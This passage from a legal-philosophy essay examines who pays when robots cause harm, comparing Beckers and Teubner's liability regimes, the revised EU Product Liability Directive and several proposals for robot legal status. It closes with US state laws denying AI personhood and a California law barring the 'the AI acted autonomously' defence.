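The hospital and the maker are likely to dispute which of the first two regimes applies, because the hospital pays under the first and the maker is the main target under the second. The hospital therefore has reason to say that its surgeon and the robot worked as one, and the maker has reason to say that the hospital handed over the task. The patient might have to wait years while they argue.

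Beckers and Teubner are also not entirely clear about how the second regime protects victims. In one passage, each member of the network is liable for its own share, and the victim can turn to a central company first only if that company coordinates the others. In their summary of the rules, however, the producer is generally the primary target. The summary's version would be much better for the patient, because if each member owes only its share and one of them is bankrupt, part of his loss goes unpaid, as it does under several liability.

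Some other scholars would hold the operator strictly liable for whatever the machine does. This would be simpler, and Beckers and Teubner admit that a uniform rule adapts more easily to new technology. But they think it would be unfair to operators when programmers or producers created the risk. In Li's case, it would make the broker pay for every loss that K1 caused, including losses from proper decisions. The same objection has some force in surgery, because even careful operations sometimes damage nerves.

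Beckers and Teubner's three regimes are much closer to what Puzio needed than the examples in her reply. They make an algorithm's legal status depend on its role in social life, and their second regime covers hybrid actions without first dividing them into human and mechanical parts. But they reserve this regime for cases in which nobody can separate the contributions. If every action involving a non-human counted as hybrid, crowbar manufacturers would have to help compensate the victims of burglaries committed with their crowbars. Jecker could add that people and companies still pay the compensation, which is roughly the accountability she wanted to keep.

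### The revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union takes a more conventional approach and treats the robot as a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which replaces the 1985 directive, keeps strict liability. As Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. They do not have to prove that the maker was at fault.

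According to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the new rules cover software however a company supplies it, and treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Courts can consider a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. Manufacturers can normally argue in their defence that a defect arose later, but not if it comes from software or updates within their control.

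Two of the changes are especially useful when several agents have contributed to an injury. If a hacker exploits a weakness in the robot, the hacker's contribution does not reduce what the manufacturer owes. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence and, in some circumstances, presume that the product was defective or caused the damage unless the company proves otherwise. These powers could matter more to the patient with the damaged nerve than any theory of agency, because he cannot interpret the robot's records himself.

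The Directive covers only part of the surgery case. Recital 9 of the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) allows national claims based on contract or fault, and the patient would normally need one of these against the surgeon or the hospital. A summary chart, *EU Product Liability Directive 101*, notes that several businesses, such as manufacturers and importers, can be jointly and severally liable for the same damage. National law would determine whether a careless surgeon is jointly liable with them. The chart adds that whoever substantially alters a product outside the manufacturer's control can become liable for it, so a hospital that reprograms its robot could take on this liability.

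According to many summaries, the Directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* reports a correction that changed this to after 8 December. Member states have until 9 December to write the Directive into national law. In late October 2026, The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) described progress as uneven, with Germany well advanced and Spain at an early stage.

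Older robots remain under the 1985 rules, so the old and new rules will both apply for about ten years. A surgical robot that a hospital bought in 2024 would normally fall under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update may bring such a product under the new ones. Two patients with the same injury from the same model of robot could therefore have different rights.

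The Union had also planned a separate AI Liability Directive, but the Commission withdrew the proposal. Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the resulting gaps in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that help produce an AI system. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back.

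Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* describes an Italian decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that already gives anyone harmed by an AI system access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and the right to claim directly against liability insurers. The right to claim against insurers would help the patient if the hospital could not pay.

The same decree makes it a crime to omit mandatory safeguards or human oversight for high-risk AI systems if this endangers life or safety. This is relevant to Jecker's worry about blame, because a prosecutor could charge a manager who switched off a required safeguard without deciding whether the surgeon or the robot made the cut. The manager would be responsible for the omission even if she was not responsible for the injury.

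### Mistakes without defects

Product liability still leaves a gap if a robot makes a mistake without being defective. If the care robot that gave an elderly woman bad advice about the weather told her to wear a light jacket in a snowstorm, a court would probably find it defective. If it relied on a good forecast that turned out to be wrong, the court probably would not, and her family might get no compensation. But they might also get none if a careful human carer had relied on the same forecast.

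The family is worse off with a robot than with a human carer only if the robot makes a mistake that would count as careless in a human and the court does not regard the robot as defective. Beckers and Teubner's first regime is meant for such cases. If a care company used the robot to provide its services, the company delegated the advice and would have to pay. But if the woman bought the robot herself, she is the user who delegated the task, so the regime would make her liable for her own illness, and her family would again have to argue that the robot was defective.

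## Should the law give robots a status of their own?

Product liability law treats a robot as something that one party makes and another uses. Several legal scholars have proposed giving robots, or other non-humans in a similar position, a legal status of their own. Legal personhood has many separable parts, so lawmakers have a range of options between treating a robot as a thing and treating it as a person.

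### A bundle of rights and duties

Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, contrasts two theories of legal personhood. On the orthodox theory, having any legal right or duty is enough to be a legal person. Kurki's bundle theory treats personhood as a cluster of "incidents", such as having fundamental rights or being liable for harm. An entity can have some of these without the others. A company, for example, can own a building and sign a lease, but it cannot marry or vote. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) mentions that women, too, once lacked political rights that men had.

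Some American states already give delivery robots the rights and duties of pedestrians on the sidewalk. On the orthodox theory, this seems to make the robots legal persons, which the legislators probably did not intend. The legislators could reply that the right of way belongs to the company that operates the robot. On the bundle theory, they don't need this reply, because one small right is not enough to make anything a person.

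A legislature could be just as selective with Fi-Do, the elderly woman's robot dog. It could make beating Fi-Do a crime, let Fi-Do own its charging station, let someone sue the burglar in Fi-Do's name, or make Fi-Do pay for a carpet it ruins. Someone could support the first of these laws and think the last one silly.

### Neither person nor thing

Eva Bernet Kempers, who studies the position of animals in private law, describes a third category emerging beside persons and things. In Germany, for example, animals have not legally been things since 1990, although the rules about things still apply to them unless another law provides otherwise. The new status came with some practical changes. If a driver injures a cat, the owner can recover vet's bills well above the price of another cat.

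This category rests mainly on a property that animals have. The French Civil Code, for instance, describes them as living beings with sentience, which Fi-Do is not. But the rule about vet's bills also makes sense because people are attached to their cats, and a legislature could copy it for robots for that reason alone. Fi-Do's owner could then recover the cost of a repair even if it exceeded Fi-Do's price. That would be sensible, though it would protect the owner rather than Fi-Do.

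Tomasz Pietrzykowski proposes making sentient animals "non-personal subjects of law". They would have a single right, to have their interests taken into account in decisions that affect them. A council planning a road through a wood would have to consider the badgers, but could still build the road. This status also depends on a property, sentience, because an animal without it would have no interests of the relevant kind. The status would not protect today's robots, but it would be useful if engineers ever built a sentient one, because courts could start protecting it at once without first deciding whether it should have other rights, such as the right to own a house.

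Diana Mocanu's proposal of partial legal capacity comes from German law, in which an entity can have the legal abilities it needs for a particular purpose and no others. An unborn child can inherit, for example, if it is later born alive. Similarly, a program that buys stock for a shop might have the capacity to make contracts on the shop's behalf but no right to keep what it buys. Its capacity would depend on its function in dealings between people. This is closer to a relation than to an inner property, but it differs from the relations Coeckelbergh and Gunkel usually discuss because it doesn't require anyone to see a face in the program or feel anything for it.

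Kamil Mamak makes the most relational proposal, that criminal law should protect people's relationships with robots. Smashing a widow's companion robot would then be a more serious offence than smashing her television, even if both cost the same. Mamak has also suggested banning violence against robots in public on grounds of public morality. Like existing bans on public nudity, this would not depend on anyone's moral status. Under this ban, people could still destroy their own robots at home.

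One problem is that people also have relationships with things other than robots. The widow may care more about her late husband's letters than about the robot, and it is not obvious why burning them should be a lesser crime. Mamak could extend the protection to the letters, but then the law would not treat robots as special. An attacker also often won't know whether anyone loves a particular robot, so courts would have to decide whether he should have guessed.

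The relational proposals give very little to the robot itself. Mamak's proposal gives it no rights, and Mocanu's gives it legal abilities for the sake of the people it deals with.

### Rights for a kind of robot

Raffael Fasel worries that giving robots rights could weaken the rights of human beings. If a legislature granted rights to any robot that could reason and plan above a certain level, someone might ask why a man with severe dementia, who cannot reason as well as the robot, should keep all of his. In *Robot Rights without Human Frights*, Fasel (2025) attributes this danger to the usual practice of basing an AI system's entitlements on its individual characteristics. He has made a similar argument about animal rights.

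Fasel proposes that any rights should depend instead on the robot's "quasi-species", a group that cannot be further subdivided and whose members have no biological species but resemble one another more than they resemble members of other groups. Every member would have the same entitlements, just as the man with dementia has human rights because he is human, whatever his abilities.

This protects the man well, but it still relies on properties. A robot belongs to its group because of what it is like, and lawmakers would presumably look at what the group's members can typically do or feel when deciding what they are owed. The resemblance is also less stable than it is among animals, because a software update could change half the robots of one model overnight. It is unclear whether the updated half would be a new quasi-species.

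The two robot seals, one of which an engineer has secretly made able to feel pain, are an awkward case for Fasel. If they belong to the same group, the sentient seal has only the rights of a group whose members normally feel nothing. If its ability to feel pain puts it in a separate group, then its individual characteristics are deciding its rights after all. Fasel could reply that law has to work with categories and will sometimes miss exceptions. That is a fair reply when exceptions are rare, but engineers could make sentient seals in large numbers.

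### What makes a river's personhood work

New Zealand's Whanganui River has a legal status that does not depend on sentience. Parliament made the river a legal person in 2017 as part of a settlement with its Māori tribes, who regard it as an ancestor and had disputed the government's control of it for more than a century. So the grounds for the law were relational, because Parliament was recognising a relationship that earlier governments had ignored.

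Declaring the river a person would have changed little on its own, because a river cannot represent itself. The law therefore appoints two guardians, one nominated by the tribes and one by the government, known together as Te Pou Tupua. They speak for the river and must promote and protect its health and wellbeing.

The parts of the riverbed that the government used to own now belong to the river, and the guardians act as the landowner. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* describes the river as belonging to a tribe, which is rather misleading given this arrangement. The law did not make anyone the owner of the water, and it left existing private rights in place.

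Finally, the government put 30 million New Zealand dollars into a fund for the river's health. Without money, the guardians could have objected to pollution but not paid anyone to measure it.

The legal scholar Christopher Stone proposed legal rights for rivers and trees in 1972. According to *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against personhood for AI, Stone wanted people to be able to act on their environmental values through the courts, and hoped this would change how communities saw themselves. The essay contrasts this with recent arguments for AI personhood, including Beckers and Teubner's, which start from the way people already interact with AI systems and conclude that the law must follow. That seems a little unfair to Beckers and Teubner, who also have the practical aim of getting victims compensated. But the contrast is useful because it leads us to ask what any proposed status would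 allow people to achieve, and for the Whanganui River the answer is clear.

### Who would speak for a robot?

These roles are much harder to fill for Fi-Do. The owner knows Fi-Do best, but she may also want to sell it or throw it away, so she is an odd choice to defend it. The maker understands Fi-Do's software but would like her to buy the next model. An official guardian would be independent, but there might be millions of robots to look after, and a guardian who has never met Fi-Do would know little about its place in the owner's life.

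Somebody would also have to pay for the guardians. If the money came from a charge on each new robot, buyers would be paying for lawyers who might one day act against them. If it came from the maker, the guardians would depend on the company they would most likely have to sue.

Even an honest and well-funded guardian would struggle to know what to ask for. The river's guardians can ask for cleaner water or a clear route for fish, and consult scientists and the tribes about whether the river is getting better. Suppose the owner wants an update that makes Fi-Do bark less. Fi-Do's guardian could object that this changes Fi-Do's personality, or accept it because the owner will then keep Fi-Do for longer. Nothing about Fi-Do seems to make one answer right. The guardian would have to invent Fi-Do's interests, and would probably end up serving whoever had the most influence over the guardian.

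*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) distinguishes natural persons, whose fundamental rights no state may revoke, from corporate persons, which states create and can dissolve. If Fi-Do's status were like a company's, a legislature could take it away, and switching Fi-Do off need not involve a conflict of rights. Such a conflict would arise if a court held that an AI system was a natural person. So a status based on a robot's usefulness or relationships would be much easier to reverse than one based on a capacity to suffer.

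The paper treats the power to dissolve a corporation as an existing off-switch. Dissolution ends the corporation's legal existence, but a program may keep running after it loses its legal status. A law that created such a status would therefore need to specify who must stop the program and ensure that they could.

### Robots and corporations

Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking robot rights metaphysically, ethically, and legally*, argue that machines are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. They also raise a legal objection that would be worrying even if that claim were wrong. In their view, the best analogy to robot rights is corporate rights, not human rights. They think corporate rights have mainly helped the owners of capital gain influence over politics and law, at the expense of workers, consumers and voters. They describe robot rights as a smoke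 screen that could protect the companies behind today's AI from legal accountability.

A company might use a robot's rights to protect itself. Suppose it sells a companion robot that talks lonely people into buying things. If the robot had a right to privacy, the company could invoke it when a regulator asked for the robot's records. If the robot had a right to free speech, the company could defend its sales talk as the robot's own opinion. If the robot had a right not to be altered, a recall might end up in court. A person can complain when someone misuses her rights this way, but the robot would presumably say whatever the company had designed it to say.

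The company might also try to make the robot pay for any harm. In SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, the law professor Michael Froomkin says that if a program were a legal person, the people who built it might be able to argue that they were not responsible for what it did. Katherine Forrest, a lawyer in private practice, points out in the same article that one legal person can own another. Whether liability then passes to the owner depends on several things, including whether the owner kept up the formalities that separate the two.

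Corporate personhood also has advantages, and Froomkin gives some of them. A company can make contracts and own property in its own name, and an injured customer can sue one company instead of having to find thousands of shareholders. But robot personhood would bring few of these benefits. Someone injured by a robot can usually sue its maker or user already, so making the robot a person would add a defendant with no money.

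The objection applies to some proposals much more than others. A company would gain little from Mamak's ban on public violence against robots, except perhaps a few sales. It could gain a great deal if a program had partial legal capacity and was itself liable for its mistakes. Mocanu's idea could avoid this, because a legislature can separate the capacity to make a contract from the liability for breaking it. But companies would lobby over how to divide these capacities and liabilities.

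Birhane and van Dijk had already made a more general case in 2020, in an article titled *Robot rights?*, like Coeckelbergh's. They recommended talking about human welfare instead, and described debates in robot ethics as "First World philosophical musings" at best. They object that the subject wastes attention, which is a different complaint, since someone could accept it and still think that robot rights would do no legal harm.

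### An algorithmic blind spot

Karthikeyan and Boudourides (2026) develop the complaint about attention in *The Algorithmic Blind Spot*. The title is their term for a pattern in which AI ethicists concentrate on possible future machines and so neglect documented harms to people. One of their examples is COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Another example is an Amazon recruiting program, since abandoned, that learned to mark down applicants from women's colleges.

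Karthikeyan and Boudourides then compare the research on the two subjects, using large databases of publications.

| | Robot rights and moral status | Reducing algorithmic bias |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 9,694 | 8,769 |
| Different grants | 1,384 | 3,808 |
| Policy documents | 136 | 902 |

Scholars have published slightly more about robot rights and moral status than about bias. But per publication, research on bias has about three times as many grants and seven times as many policy documents. The gap in grants held for most of the period but narrowed in the final year.

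Karthikeyan and Boudourides see similar publication numbers and very different funding as evidence of the blind spot, but this looks more like evidence against it. If robot rights were drawing money and political attention away from people, we would expect the differences to be reversed. They also claim elsewhere in the paper that research on harm to people is comparatively underfunded, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. At most, the figures show that philosophers write a lot about robots' moral status and that policymakers mostly ignore them.

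The authors deny that work on one subject necessarily displaces work on the other, and they accept that questions about moral status are legitimate. Their recommendations are also easy to accept without the statistics, and a defender of robot rights could support them all. The authors want designers to reduce bias from the start, affected people to be able to understand and contest decisions, and someone to be clearly responsible when an AI system causes harm.

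### Does Gellers answer the objection?

In *The flawed case against more-than-human rights*, published by OpenGlobalRights, Gellers replies to three objections: that rights for non-humans are dangerous, that they distract us from more urgent problems, and that they take something away from human beings.

Gellers's answer about distraction is convincing. He follows Sætra and Eduard Fosch-Villaronga, who think deciding which problems a society should put first is a job for politics rather than science. A philosopher who stopped writing about robots would probably not start auditing recruitment software. The figures that Karthikeyan and Boudourides collected also support Gellers, since regulators have been able to concentrate on bias while philosophers wrote about other subjects.

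Gellers rejects the claim that new rights come at the expense of old ones. Human rights have largely developed by including groups who were once excluded, and recognising a new right does not cancel an existing one. New rights may conflict with old ones, but courts and legislatures can settle such conflicts, as they already do.

Many rights can be extended to others without taking anything from those who already have them. My freedom of religion does not shrink when my neighbour gets hers. But compensation is much closer to a fixed sum, and as the surgery case showed, giving a robot a share of the liability can leave the patient with less. The history that Gellers relies on also leaves out corporations, which gained rights too. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale think that workers and consumers were worse off as a result. Gellers needs some reason to expect that robot rights would follow the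 pattern of women's rights rather than that of corporate rights.

Gellers's answer about danger is his weakest. To the worry that talk of robot rights helps corporations "seeking to evade liability for the actions of their products", he replies that we should prepare for an uncertain future instead of ignoring it. But people who raise this worry are preparing for the future, because they have thought about what companies might do with robot rights and want to prevent it. Gellers shows that we can care about non-humans without caring less about people, but he does not show that someone harmed by a robot would still have anyone to hold accountable.

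Gellers also observes that critics of robot rights often say nothing against rights for nature and animals, which he presents as an inconsistency. But there is a good reason to treat robots differently, because a robot usually has a maker that could benefit from the robot's status, for instance by using it to reduce what the maker owes. The Whanganui River is legally a person too, but no company made it or can use its status in this way.

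Gellers could answer the accountability objection by separating rights from liability. A legislature might protect robots from certain kinds of treatment while requiring makers and users to pay for any damage robots do. This would remove the most obvious advantage for companies, but they could still invoke a robot's privacy or speech rights against a regulator, so the legislature would also have to choose the protections carefully. Gellers acknowledges that more-than-human rights need careful thought about how they would work in practice, and quotes Arpitha Kodiveri's question of who has the authority to defend nature's interests. That question is even more important for robots, because a robot's maker will often be the first to offer to represent it.

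### The European Parliament's electronic persons

The best-known official proposal for robot personhood was about liability. On 16 February 2017, the European Parliament passed a resolution on civil law rules for robotics and asked the European Commission to consider several legal solutions, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Another was to eventually give the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

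This status would have depended mainly on a property of the robot, its autonomy. The resolution also went beyond paying for damage, suggesting that electronic personality might apply wherever robots made autonomous decisions or dealt independently with people. It did not make any robot a legal person, because the Parliament was only making recommendations.

*Tool or Colleague?* recounts that hundreds of experts in AI and robotics signed an open letter against giving robots legal personality. They objected on technical, ethical and legal grounds, and argued that such a status was inappropriate whichever existing legal model it followed. Later European proposals did not include electronic persons.

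The experts' conclusion was perhaps too broad, because partial legal capacity could be much more modest than what the Parliament described. But they were right to be suspicious of the Parliament's version, because an electronic person, like the surgical robot, could pay only with somebody else's money. The revised Product Liability Directive does not rely on electronic persons.

*Tool or Colleague?* also quotes the philosopher Mary Midgley, who thought it impossible "to treat something as both a tool and a colleague". This isn't obviously true. A blind woman's guide dog is her property and also her partner when they cross the road. But the dog cannot take the blame for her if she trips someone up.

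### American laws against AI personhood

Some legislatures in the United States have ruled out legal personhood for robots by statute. Idaho was the first, in 2022. Tammy Nichols, who introduced the bill, warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, a tree that owned itself and brothels with robot sex workers. The resulting section of the Idaho Code, *Personhood Status* (2023), denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects", but does not change the existing personhood of corporations and towns.

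Utah followed in 2024 with a longer list. The Utah Code's chapter on legal personhood (2024) bars any court, legislature or other public body with the power to make rules or decide cases from recognising legal personhood in AI, land, a body of water, a plant, an animal, atmospheric gases, the weather or an astronomical object. The bill's sponsor, Walt Brooks, told a committee that the bill "identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it". But Liebman points out that corporations are still legal persons in Utah, so even there personhood is not limited to human beings.

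North Dakota often appears on the same list, but Liebman explains that the law it passed in 2023 only defines "person" for interpreting other statutes. The original bill would have denied personhood to AI, animals and corporations, but legislators removed that prohibition before passing it.

Tennessee joined them in April 2026. According to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025), the word "person" in the state's code no longer includes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, hardware or any type of machine. In Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the sponsors justified the bill by saying that companies had appointed robots as chief executives and that people had tried to run chatbots for public office.

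Similar bills have stalled elsewhere. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) shows no action on it after 21 April. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, said that AI should not have "any more rights than a hammer would". The Missouri House of Representatives' proposed *HB 1746* would declare AI systems non-sentient for all purposes under state law and prevent anyone from marrying one.

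Utah's law is not entirely clear about what it prohibits. It defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or of another kind of person. If this means all of those rights and obligations together, the state could still give a robot a few rights, as Mocanu suggests. If it means any of them, the law would prohibit even Pietrzykowski's single right. Either reading would allow Mamak's proposal, because a law against smashing companion robots gives the robots no rights. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights organisation, has challenged Utah's law as vague and unconstitutional in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025).

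These laws also leave a gap for companies. Liebman describes an argument by Linda Halsey that Idaho's ban conflicts with the personhood of "autonomous corporations", which are run by AI systems. If a program ran a company with little human involvement, the company would be a legal person in Idaho even though the program would not. The company could own property and sign contracts, and the program would make its decisions. For anyone who shares the worry about corporate rights, this is probably a greater concern than a self-owning tree.

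### Deciding what AI is

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that the state laws are too categorical. The author, Tony Rost, counts at least nine states that have introduced or enacted laws denying AI consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. None of these laws expires or provides for scientific review, and none distinguishes today's systems from future ones. Rost grants that no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness. But in a survey of 582 AI researchers, the median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI systems would have some kind of inner experience within a decade.

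Rost suggests that each ban should lapse after ten years unless legislators renew it, or that a major scientific assessment could trigger a review. He cites the United Kingdom's standing committee on animal sentience, which advises Parliament as the evidence develops.

Rost's criticism is more persuasive against Missouri's law than against Tennessee's. A legislature can decide who counts as a person in its own statutes, as Tennessee's did, but it cannot decide what a machine can feel, so Missouri's declaration could one day be false. Rost overstates his case when he writes that every such law closes the question permanently, since a later legislature can repeal it. But legislatures rarely do, which is a good reason to give these laws an expiry date.

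The disputes about robots and rivers are also connected. In November 2024, voters in Everett, Washington, gave legal rights to the Snohomish River. Three months later, a state representative criticised a "radical, anti-development agenda" and introduced a bill to prohibit legal status for various non-humans. His bill used the list from Utah's law, so it covered AI too. Rost concludes that in most of these states nobody debated AI consciousness on its own terms. Gellers and the bill's supporters agree that the rights of robots and rivers should be considered together. But the case for the river's guardians is strong without reference to robots, and a town that wants to protect its river has reason to keep the two issues separate.

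### Keeping someone accountable

Many supporters of the bans say they want to stop companies from blaming their machines. Maynard gave this as a reason for his bill in Oklahoma. In Ohio, Thaddeus Claggett proposed a bill under which AI systems could not own property, run companies or marry. Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems* reports that the bill would also hold human owners or developers responsible for any harm.

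Denying personhood does not achieve this by itself. A company can say its chatbot acted unpredictably without claiming the chatbot is a person. In November 2026, Claggett, who also chairs the committee that handles Ohio's AI bills, said none of them was ready for a vote. One would fine developers up to $50,000 each time their models encouraged self-harm or violence. According to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, Claggett objected that the problem arises generations down the line from the developers, with "a bot acting through its SI systems" ("SI" is short for "super intelligence"). He may have a point about developers who have lost control of how others use their models, but his objection is close to the excuse his own bill was meant to rule out.

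In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 316, which prevents a developer from defending a lawsuit by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Random Length News, *Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Children Online From AI*, 2025). The law does not decide whether AI could ever be a person or feel anything. It removes only one defence, so an injured person still has to show why the developer should pay.
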